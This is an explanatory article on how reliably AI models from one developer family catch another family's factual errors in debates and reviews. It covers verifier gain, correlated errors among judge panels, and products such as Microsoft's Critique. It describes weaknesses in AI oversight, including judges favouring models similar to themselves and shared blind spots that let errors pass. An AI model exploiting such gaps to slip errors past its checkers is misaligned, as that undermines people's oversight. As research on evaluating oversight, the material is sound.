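# How reliably AI models from one family judge another family's factual errors in automated debates

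## What it means for one AI model to check another's facts

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that sometimes contains false statements. Checking that text by hand is slow, and much of it needs an expert, so developers, researchers and businesses often have a second model read the text and report the errors it finds. The text may be a short answer, a long research report, or the transcript of a debate between two models.

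The model that checks the facts often comes from a different company than the model it checks, in the hope that it will notice the other's errors. People then tend to treat its findings as established. A researcher may write that a model made 10 factual errors in a debate when another model has only flagged 10 statements as errors. Whether flagged errors match actual errors closely enough to substitute for them is an empirical question, and answering it requires being clear about who does what in the check.

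### Debater, critic and judge

A *debater* is a model that argues for an answer or a side, and its factual claims are the ones being checked. A *critic* looks for errors in another model's output and states them. A *judge*, which may be a model or a person, reads the answer, the debate or the critique and gives a verdict. One model can fill two of these roles at once. For example, a model that marks an answer "incorrect" and lists its reasons is both judge and critic.

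Distinguishing the critic from the judge is useful because one can be wrong when the other is right. A critique may contain a dozen statements, some right and some wrong, while a verdict is a single decision. A judge can reach the right verdict by relying on a critique that is mostly mistaken.

A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen. A check is *cross-family* when the critic or judge comes from a different family than the model being checked, and *same-family* otherwise. The distinction can blur because some developers build on another company's published weights or train on a rival model's output, so models from different families may have much in common.

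### Three procedures that share the name "debate"

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two debaters take opposing sides and a judge decides between them. They hoped that a judge who could not work out the answer alone could still follow an argument in which each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In their experiments with images, the debaters revealed information that helped a judge with limited access to a picture classify it more accurately. In many later debate studies, researchers assign the sides, so a debater may have to defend an answer it would not have given itself.

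*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a different arrangement, in which a proposer writes a solution to a problem and a critic responds to it. The critic reads the solution and commits to agreeing or disagreeing with it before the speeches begin. There are two rounds of speeches, and both participants speak at the same time, so neither sees the other's speech until the round is over. The judge then reads the whole transcript and labels the solution correct or incorrect. Neither participant has to defend a position it judges false, and the critic is free to say that the solution is right, so the critic's job is much closer to fact-checking than to advocacy.

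To find out what the critic adds, researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for its answer to a judge and no critic replies. A simpler version also removes the argument, so the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain-language account of the same experiments, likens this to the common practice of asking a model to grade an answer directly.

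Elasky and colleagues ran their experiments on programming problems and coloured-grid logic puzzles, where a program can check whether an answer is right. They leave open whether their results carry over to subjects without such a test, and most factual claims in a debate about history or economic policy have none. In all five of their pairings, the debater and the judge came from the same developer. For example, Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how a critic affects a judge's verdict, but hardly any about the effect of using a judge from a different family.

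"Debate" can also mean a group discussion. In a method Yilun Du and colleagues published in 2023, several models each answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The aim is a common answer, and a majority vote can settle any remaining disagreement. Every model is both debater and critic. If they all start with the same wrong belief, the procedure stops because they agree, and there is no separate judge to challenge the error.

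A finding that "debate improves accuracy" can refer to the accuracy of a judge's verdict after two opposing speeches or after a critique, or of the answer a group settles on. Evidence that debate improves one of these is only weak evidence that it improves the others.

### An automated debate tournament

Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark is a working example of the two-sided kind. It ranks language models by having them debate each other. Each pair debates a motion twice, swapping sides for the second debate so that neither benefits from having the easier side. A panel of three models from different families decides who won. Where feasible, the panel excludes the debaters' families, in case judges favour models from their own family. For a debate between two families, this requires five developers with models good enough to judge, two for the debaters and three for the panel.

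In a mid-2026 snapshot, the judges agreed on the winner in about 58% of cases. When both judges being compared named a clear winner, agreement rose to about 85%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from debates that at least one judge found too close to call. Two judges picking the winner by coin toss would agree half the time, so 85% is good evidence that the judges respond to something real in the transcripts.

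A model's debate wins are poor evidence that the judges respond to factual accuracy. A model that wins both of its debates on a motion has argued successfully both for and against it. The motion cannot be both true and false, so the two wins demonstrate the model's skill at arguing.

A good debate judge also has to consider much besides the facts. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues tested language models as judges on more than 600 human-annotated debate speeches. They say that judging such speeches involves weighing several qualities, including the strength and relevance of the arguments, the organisation of the speech, and its style and tone. Suppose one debater makes three false claims in an otherwise well-argued case, while the other gets every fact right but never answers the main point. Three competent judges might all choose the first debater, and they might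 be correct by the standards of debate.

Judges can also agree because they share an error. If a debater repeats a common misconception and all three judges accept it, their agreement will look the same as agreement on a true claim. Only comparing their verdicts with the right answers can distinguish the two cases.

### Scoring a critic claim by claim

Scoring a critic requires *ground truth*, the labels that researchers treat as correct. These labels may come from people, a trusted source or a program. Judged against these labels, a critic can be wrong by accepting a false claim (a *missed error*) or by marking a true claim as wrong (a *false alarm*).

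In an invented example, a debate transcript contains 40 checkable claims, 8 of which are false. A critic reads it and raises 10 flags, 6 of which are correct.

| | Flagged by the critic | Accepted by the critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 6 | 2 (missed errors) | 8 |
| True claims | 4 (false alarms) | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that mark real errors, here 6 out of 10, or 0.6. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the critic flagged, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of true claims that the critic flagged, here 4 out of 32, or 0.125.

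Someone who saw only the number of flags would report 10 errors where there are 8. The difference is only two because two missed errors partly offset four false alarms. Another critic could also raise 10 flags on the same transcript and be right about only one.

Simple accuracy can also mislead. The critic in the example classifies 34 of the 40 claims correctly, or 85%. A critic that flagged nothing would be useless but would still score 80%, because 32 of the claims are true. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by using macro-F1. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 score for the wrong items and the F1 score for the right ones, so the rarer kind counts as much as the more common one. The critic in the example gets 0.67 on the false claims and 0.90 on the true ones, for a macro-F1 of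 about 0.79. The critic that flags nothing gets 0 and 0.89, for a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

Precision also depends on how many errors there are to find. If the same critic reads a cleaner transcript, with only 2 false claims among the 40, and its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it will on average raise 1.5 correct flags and 4.75 false alarms. Its precision will fall from 0.6 to 0.24, even though the critic is no worse than before. A precision figure from error-ridden text therefore does not transfer to text by a more careful writer, and a critic that had high precision on weak models' text may raise mostly false alarms on a strong model's.

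The term "false positive" has two opposite senses in the research literature. When the task is to detect errors, a false positive is a true claim that the critic marked as wrong. When the task is to approve answers, it is a wrong answer that was approved. Elasky and colleagues use the second sense. When they write that debate lowers the judge's false positive rate, they mean that the judge endorses fewer wrong answers and so misses fewer errors. A reader who assumed the first sense would wrongly conclude that debate had made the judge less prone to groundless objections.

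### Who relies on such checks

Cross-family checking is already part of office software. In March 2026 Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that compiles long reports. A GPT model writes the report, and a Claude model then reviews it for "accuracy, completeness, and citation integrity", according to a company statement quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude*. Mousicos's *Microsoft Unveils Copilot Cowork And AI Researcher Upgrades* (2026) reports that Microsoft hopes to let the two models swap roles later. Critique is open to customers in an early-access programme, and Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* lists it as the default once a customer's administrator has allowed Anthropic's models. A companion mode, Model Council, has GPT and Claude each write a full report on the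 same question and adds a summary of where the reports agree and differ.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports results on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields. Researcher with Critique gained 7.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9, and finished 13.88% ahead of Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. Because this compares two companies' whole products, it does not isolate what the reviewing model added, or how much of that came from using a Claude model instead of a second GPT. DRACO scores completeness and objectivity as well as accuracy, so a higher total does not necessarily mean that the reviewer caught more false statements.

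Some business leaders in Britain now use one AI to fact-check another, as Woollacott reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (2026), drawing on a survey by the research firm GWI. In the survey, 56% of the leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading, and 35% reported customer complaints as a result.

Researchers use one model's judgements of another's work to measure its quality. A Harvard working paper from the autumn of 2026 compared AI-written reviews of unpublished academic papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the AI reviews and that GPT-5.5, acting as judge, favoured them over the experts' reports. Former journal editors who compared the reviews blind also preferred the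 AI-written ones in the large majority of cases, as Dolan reported in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026). The editors' judgement makes it much less likely that the result is a quirk of GPT-5.5. But these preferences do not show how many of the faults listed in the preferred reviews are real.

Researchers disagree about what makes such checks work. Some think a critic from another family catches more errors because a model with different training is less likely to share the writer's mistakes. Sceptics reply that the families learn from much the same text, so a critic from another family would still miss many of the same errors. Others think access to sources matters more than the choice of family, because a critic that cannot look anything up can only compare the writer's claims with its own memory.

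## The view that a critic from another family catches more errors

A model that has learned something false is unlikely to flag the same error in another model's answer. If Qwen's training left it with the wrong date for a treaty, a second Qwen model, trained on much the same text, may well have the same date and miss the error. A model from another developer learned from a different selection of text, so it is more likely to have the right date or a different wrong one, and either would lead it to dispute Qwen's answer. The same argument applies to reasoning, since a model that tends to skip a certain step in a proof will probably overlook the gap when a related model skips it.

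In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue for having an outside model audit another model's reasoning. They compare this to a finding from social psychology that people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. They argue that models from one family probably have correlated blind spots because they share a training lineage. If so, a second GPT model would catch fewer errors in GPT's writing than Claude would, and Microsoft is right to have Claude review it.

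### Thirty-seven models checking one another's answers

The main evidence for this view comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One model, the *solver*, answered a question, and another, the *verifier*, reasoned step by step in the role of a teacher and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The verifier therefore acted as a judge, and the study did not score its reasons.

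The questions came from nine datasets. The researchers generated three of them, which covered Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, a logic problem in which the solver must make every clause of a formula true. Two others covered school and competition mathematics, and four tested common sense, science and social science. Each verifier checked its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

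Lu and colleagues use an unusual definition of family, in which a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, belongs to a different family than the finished version of the same model. Their main results use 21 finished models in four groups: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its own R1 model, so 17 of the 21 descend from Qwen and many "cross-family" checks are between related models. If shared ancestry makes models miss errors, this grouping should have shrunk the difference between families, so the grouping is no reason to dismiss a difference that still appeared. But the results are better evidence about differences in training than about differences between companies.

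### Verifier gain

To measure how useful a verifier is, Lu and colleagues imagine a solver that keeps answering a question until the verifier accepts an answer. *Verifier gain* is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share the solver gets right without any checking. (They call the first of these shares the verifier's precision. It describes the answers a verifier accepts, so it is a different quantity from the precision of a critic's flags.)

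Let *a* be the solver's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *m* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is its rate of missed errors. Then:

gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*m*) − *a*

In an invented example, a solver gives 100 answers and 60 are right. Two verifiers each accept 90% of the right answers, but one accepts 30% of the wrong answers and the other accepts 60%.

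| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 82% | 69% |
| Verifier gain | 22 points | 9 points |

Any verifier that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones has a gain of zero.

The formula assumes unlimited attempts, so Lu and colleagues also tested the procedure itself with 144 solver–verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a higher calculated gain improved more, and the calculated gains matched the actual improvements more closely with ten attempts than with three.

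### Results by family, similarity and training

Among the newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gains were largest when the verifier checked models from other families, smaller when it checked others in its own family, and minimal when it checked itself. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained somewhat from checking their own work.

Models that were better at solving problems also gave more accurate verdicts overall. However, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family than weaker models did, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

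Lu and colleagues then tested whether the similarity between two models' solutions could explain their results. They converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and averaged the cosine similarity between the two models' solutions to the same problems. Verifiers missed more errors when their solutions were more similar to the solver's, both within and across families. The gain also fell as similarity rose in cross-family pairs, but gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. Missed errors also increased with similarity under a second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text.

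The similarity result is more useful than the family averages for choosing a critic, because it suggests that some critics from other families are much better choices than others. It is weaker as an explanation, because two solutions that reach the same wrong answer tend to look alike, so the measure partly captures the shared mistakes it is supposed to explain.

Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems to a right answer, widened the gap. Lu and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of the Qwen models. Training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models missed more of their own errors and gained less from checking their own answers, but they, especially Qwen3, gained more from checking other families' answers.

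They suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check adds little. To test this, they searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The pattern fits their explanation, but it is based on only four groups of models, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

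The errors left in a reasoning model's final answer are the ones its own checking missed, so the same model will probably miss them again. A different model has not yet checked the answer and may catch some of them. This explanation does not require a model to favour its own work.

### Whether weaker solvers explain the result

Lu and colleagues did not hold the solver's strength fixed across their three settings. Every verifier faced the same pool of solvers, but each setting covers a different part of it. When Qwen3-32B checks itself, the solver is one of the strongest models in the study, whereas its average for checking other families includes answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion.

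This affects verifier gain even when the verifier's acceptance rates stay the same. Verifier A in the example above accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its gain is 26 points for a solver that is right 30% of the time, 22 points at 60%, and 6 points at 90%. A strong solver has little room to improve, so a strong model's gain from checking itself will be small even if it judges its own work fairly.

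Weaker models also make errors that are easier to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and language-reasoning questions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Kinship could have contributed to the lower figure, since both models are Qwen. But in all three subjects, nearly all the models caught fewer errors as the models they were checking got stronger. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake through a consistent argument.

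Together these two effects could produce much of the pattern that Lu and colleagues attribute to family. Reasoning training made Qwen3 a far stronger solver, which left less room for self-checking to improve its answers and probably made its remaining errors harder to find. The other families' answers stayed much the same while the verifier improved. Self-checking would therefore look worse after training, and cross-family checking better, even if family had no influence.

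The same problem affects comparisons of which errors models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that, on average, errors on factual claims are less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. But among models of similar size, the correlations for same-family and cross-family pairs overlap substantially.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a check on this view with stronger models and human labels. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, and expert annotators spent more than 500 hours marking each step right or wrong. The three models then checked one another's steps. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. Gemini caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions,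 as the family view predicts. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, catching a smaller share of errors there than in its own.

A fairer test gives every verifier the same wrong answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Verification Mirage*, using six small models that read both images and text. The models answered questions about medical images, and then each one judged the wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for verifiers that accept more answers in general and for models whose errors all verifiers tend to accept. Each model's odds of accepting an error were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. A verifier that accepted half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of comparable errors of its own.

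This is much stronger evidence than a difference between averages, because easy errors from weak solvers cannot explain it. It also supports the simple explanation that the verifier would have made the mistake itself, since models that answered the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79% of cases. However, the experiment compares a model's own errors with those of all other models, so it doesn't show whether another model from the same family would be nearly as bad at catching them as the model itself or nearly as good as a model from a different family.

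### Checking reasoning and checking recall

Some answers contain most of what a verifier needs to check them. To check a completed Sudoku grid, a verifier only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box, which is much easier than filling in the grid. But to check a sentence that gives the date of a treaty, the verifier has to know the date already or look it up.

Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics datasets than on the science, social science and common-sense questions, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. They describe this as extending a result from *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the "generation-verification gap" that verifier gain builds on. In that paper, models could improve their own Sudoku answers by checking them, but not their answers to factual recall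 questions.

Factual claims in debates mostly depend on recall, so the large gains on puzzles and mathematics are a poor guide to them. A critic that cannot consult sources helps with such claims only if it knows something the debater does not, so how much it knows may matter more than who made it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared 14 models and found that those that made up fewer facts in their own writing also tended to be better at locating false passages in a given text.

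Recognising a fact is easier than producing it, so checking an answer is still easier in one respect than recalling it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-7B answered 3,500 trivia questions and then checked its answers. It confirmed 95% of its right answers and 50.4% of its wrong ones. Checks with those rates would still be useful, giving a verifier gain of about 14 points for a solver that is right 60% of the time.

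In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found the same advantage in larger models. They asked GPT and Gemini models about past stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, first as open questions and then as statements to accept or reject. GPT-5.4 answered 45% of the open questions correctly but judged 73% of the statements correctly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 65% and 83%. The comparison overstates the advantage of checking, since random guessing would be right about half the statements but would almost never produce a correct basketball score.

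More reasoning did not make GPT-5.4 better at catching false statements. When the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium, the share of true statements it accepted rose from 82% to 90%, but the share of false statements it rejected fell slightly, from 64% to 61%. A model can often find a mistake in a proof by working through it again, but more reasoning will not supply a fact it never learned, such as a basketball score from 2013.

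The same study provides some direct support for using a second family to check facts. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed about a false statement, Gemini was usually the one that rejected it, but GPT-5.4 did so in about 29% of cases, so even the weaker checker caught errors that the stronger one accepted. However, the two models accepted the same false statements between 1.4 and 3.3 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent, which made the second check less useful than its accuracy alone would suggest.

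### Tests with newer models and factual errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the closest replication with leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, a mix of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, one of them factual. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, GPT-5.4, and two Gemini 2.5 models.

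GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors on average, compared with 48% for Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro also found 48%, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash found 35%. The GPT and Gemini reviewers all came from a different family than the writer, but only GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude, so the results seem to reflect the reviewers' ability more than their family. Across all types of error, GPT-5.4's F1 score was 32.3% and Claude's was 28.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

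Combining reviewers gave a clearer result. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from replacing one Claude review with one from a better reviewer. The scoring could also have lowered Claude's results, because the program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in this comparison were in English.

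Song also ran a small fact-checking test on 12 news articles from a single source. Over three runs each, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors and Claude found 55.8%. Together they found 86.0%, so Claude evidently caught some errors that GPT-5.4 missed in all three of its runs. However, the combined figure comes from six runs, and three more runs of GPT-5.4 might have found some of the same errors.

A critic from another family can also raise false alarms. Song's automatic classification attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer said a real tool or feature did not exist.

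None of these experiments had a debater arguing back. The verifiers in Lu and colleagues' study judged one answer at a time, and Song's reviewers read finished documents. A critic in a debate has to read an argument written to persuade. Wang and colleagues came closer to that situation. They gave Qwen2.5-72B factual multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a remark that most people had chosen a particular option. A second model then received the same question and cue, along with Qwen's reasoning, and gave the final answer.

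With the majority-opinion cue, Qwen alone was right 83% of the time. Adding GPT-4o as auditor raised this to 88.7%, but each of the other four outside auditors lowered it. The largest drop came from Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi answered 87.5% of the questions correctly by itself, more than any other model tested, but only 40% after reading Qwen's reasoning. The results also varied with the cue. When the user stated a preferred answer, the auditor GLM-5, from Zhipu AI, raised accuracy from 65.5% to 89%, while GPT-4o slightly lowered it. Wang and colleagues had no matching same-family auditor for Qwen2.5-72B, so they could not measure the effect of changing the family. Their results do show that a model from another family can do much worse after reading another model's argument than it does alone.

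## The view that different families miss the same errors

Sceptics doubt that models from different developers make different mistakes, because the models are trained so similarly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with answers that public leaderboards had collected. The answers came from 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and from 71 models on about 14,000 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

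For each pair of models, the study took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On the HELM questions, which each have three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

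Coming from the same company added fairly little to this agreement. With accuracy held fixed, two models from one company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often on HELM and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face questions, where sharing a base architecture added another 8. More accurate models also matched more often. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5 points. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

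However, two models with nothing in common could also choose the same wrong answers much more often than random picking would predict. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some of the wrong options tempting, and a model that knows a little about the subject will rule out the implausible ones. Better models might match more often. This weakens the inference that shared training causes the matches. The cause matters less to someone choosing a critic, because a debater's false claims are often tempting too, and a critic that finds them plausible for any reason will miss them.

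Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure compares their observed agreement, *c*, with the agreement *e* expected from two independent models that are equally accurate:

similarity = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

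A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. In an invented example, two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so *e* is 0.653. If the two models actually agree on 75% of the questions, their similarity is 0.097 / 0.347, or 0.28. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.)

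Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which would fit the idea that developers' similar training methods contribute to it.

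They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble good judges, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. The study cannot show that similarity caused the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

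This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers missed more errors when their own solutions resembled the solver's. On both views, similar models tend to miss each other's errors. The views differ on whether having different developers is a good sign that two models are different.

### Nine judges from seven families

The best-known figure on the sceptical side comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as the correct answer. The 1,000 items were divided equally among those with low, moderate and high disagreement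 between the human labellers.

Kohli then asked how many independent judges the panel was worth, using a formula that statisticians developed for surveys. If *k* judges make errors with a mean correlation of *r*, then:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with uncorrelated errors are worth nine votes, and nine judges with identical errors are worth one. The mean correlation across the panel's 36 pairs was 0.391, which gives:

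9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Adding judges with the same correlation would hardly help. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so no number of such judges could be worth more than about 2.6 votes. Five of the nine judges together were already worth 1.96 votes on average.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8% by itself. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to more accurate judges, closed no more than 11% of this gap on any dataset, apart from one unstable method that helped on one dataset and hurt on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456, and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

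All nine judges, drawn from seven families, gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. If the judges' errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

Family explained little of the correlation. The two same-family pairs had correlations of 0.437 and 0.435, and pairs from different families averaged 0.389. Two pairs are too few for a firm comparison, but the three highest correlations in the panel were all between models from different families: Claude with Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude (0.588), and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.564). When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven remaining judges were worth 1.93 votes.

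### Whether ambiguous questions explain the correlation

Many of these items may have no right answer. At least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 items. Suppose 45 of the 100 people call an item neutral, 40 say the second sentence follows, and 15 see a contradiction. If all nine models say it follows, the formula counts nine shared errors, even though 40 people would agree with them.

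Kohli's checks suggest that ambiguity is only part of the explanation. On those 179 clearer items, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which is better but still far from nine. The panel was worth 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

A comparison with people also supports this view. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 that people had given each item. The simulated people had no shared training, so their errors could be correlated only because some items were harder or more ambiguous than others. A panel of ten was worth 5.79 independent votes on the main dataset, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. The models' correlation was nearly five times as high.

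The best single judge also beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on two other language-inference datasets and RewardBench. This comparison overstates the single judge's practical advantage, because a user needs labelled items to know which judge is best.

Other panels have produced similar counts. In *RoPoLL* (2026), 13 judges rated the quality of responses on three datasets. The mean correlation between judges was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on the third, whose reference labels GPT-4 had written. At those correlations, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.0 independent votes on the first two datasets and 1.4 on the third. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, but this is not independent confirmation because they drew on the same collection of language-inference items as Kohli.

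None of these tasks is fact-checking. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another doesn't require knowledge of treaties or inflation figures, and models that read a sentence the same way may still know different facts. The cause of the correlation is also uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors were correlated even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. It lists shared training, unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data could not show which were responsible.

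### What a change of family is worth on factual claims

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* comes closer to fact-checking, because its 15 open-weight models from five families judged whether fixed claims were true or false. The paper also explains why a lower correlation between families may bring only a small benefit. If two critics accept shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share that both accept is:

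missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that arises because the critics tend to miss the same errors. A second critic whose misses differ more from the first's reduces the second term, while a more accurate one usually reduces both. In an invented example, a user whose first critic misses 20% of errors is choosing a second critic. The example uses the paper's average correlations, which are 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families.

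| Second critic | Errors it misses | Correlation with the first | Errors missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally good | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally good | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The measured benefit was even smaller, with both models accepting 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. Under a second way of reading the models' judgements, the correlation was again lower in cross-family pairs (0.35, against 0.42 in same-family pairs), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher (8.9%, against 8.4%). That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of the two models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

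These family comparisons use probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it treats a claim as true. A critic's written verdict can differ from a probe's result, but across all pairs the error correlations were similar, at 0.25 for written verdicts and 0.28 for probes. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect a much larger benefit from written verdicts.

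Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 judge configurations to validate labels for products in online shops. Errors had a mean correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes by Kohli's formula, but it outperformed every member, so a panel with few effective votes can still be useful. Adding another family helped more than adding another prompt, though another prompt is a weak baseline.

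Models do differ in useful ways, but those differences have to be measured. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with models that made different errors. They needed items that people had already labelled to choose these replacements. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, while the models they replaced ranked in the top six, so the strongest judges' errors must have overlapped.

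### One hundred planted errors

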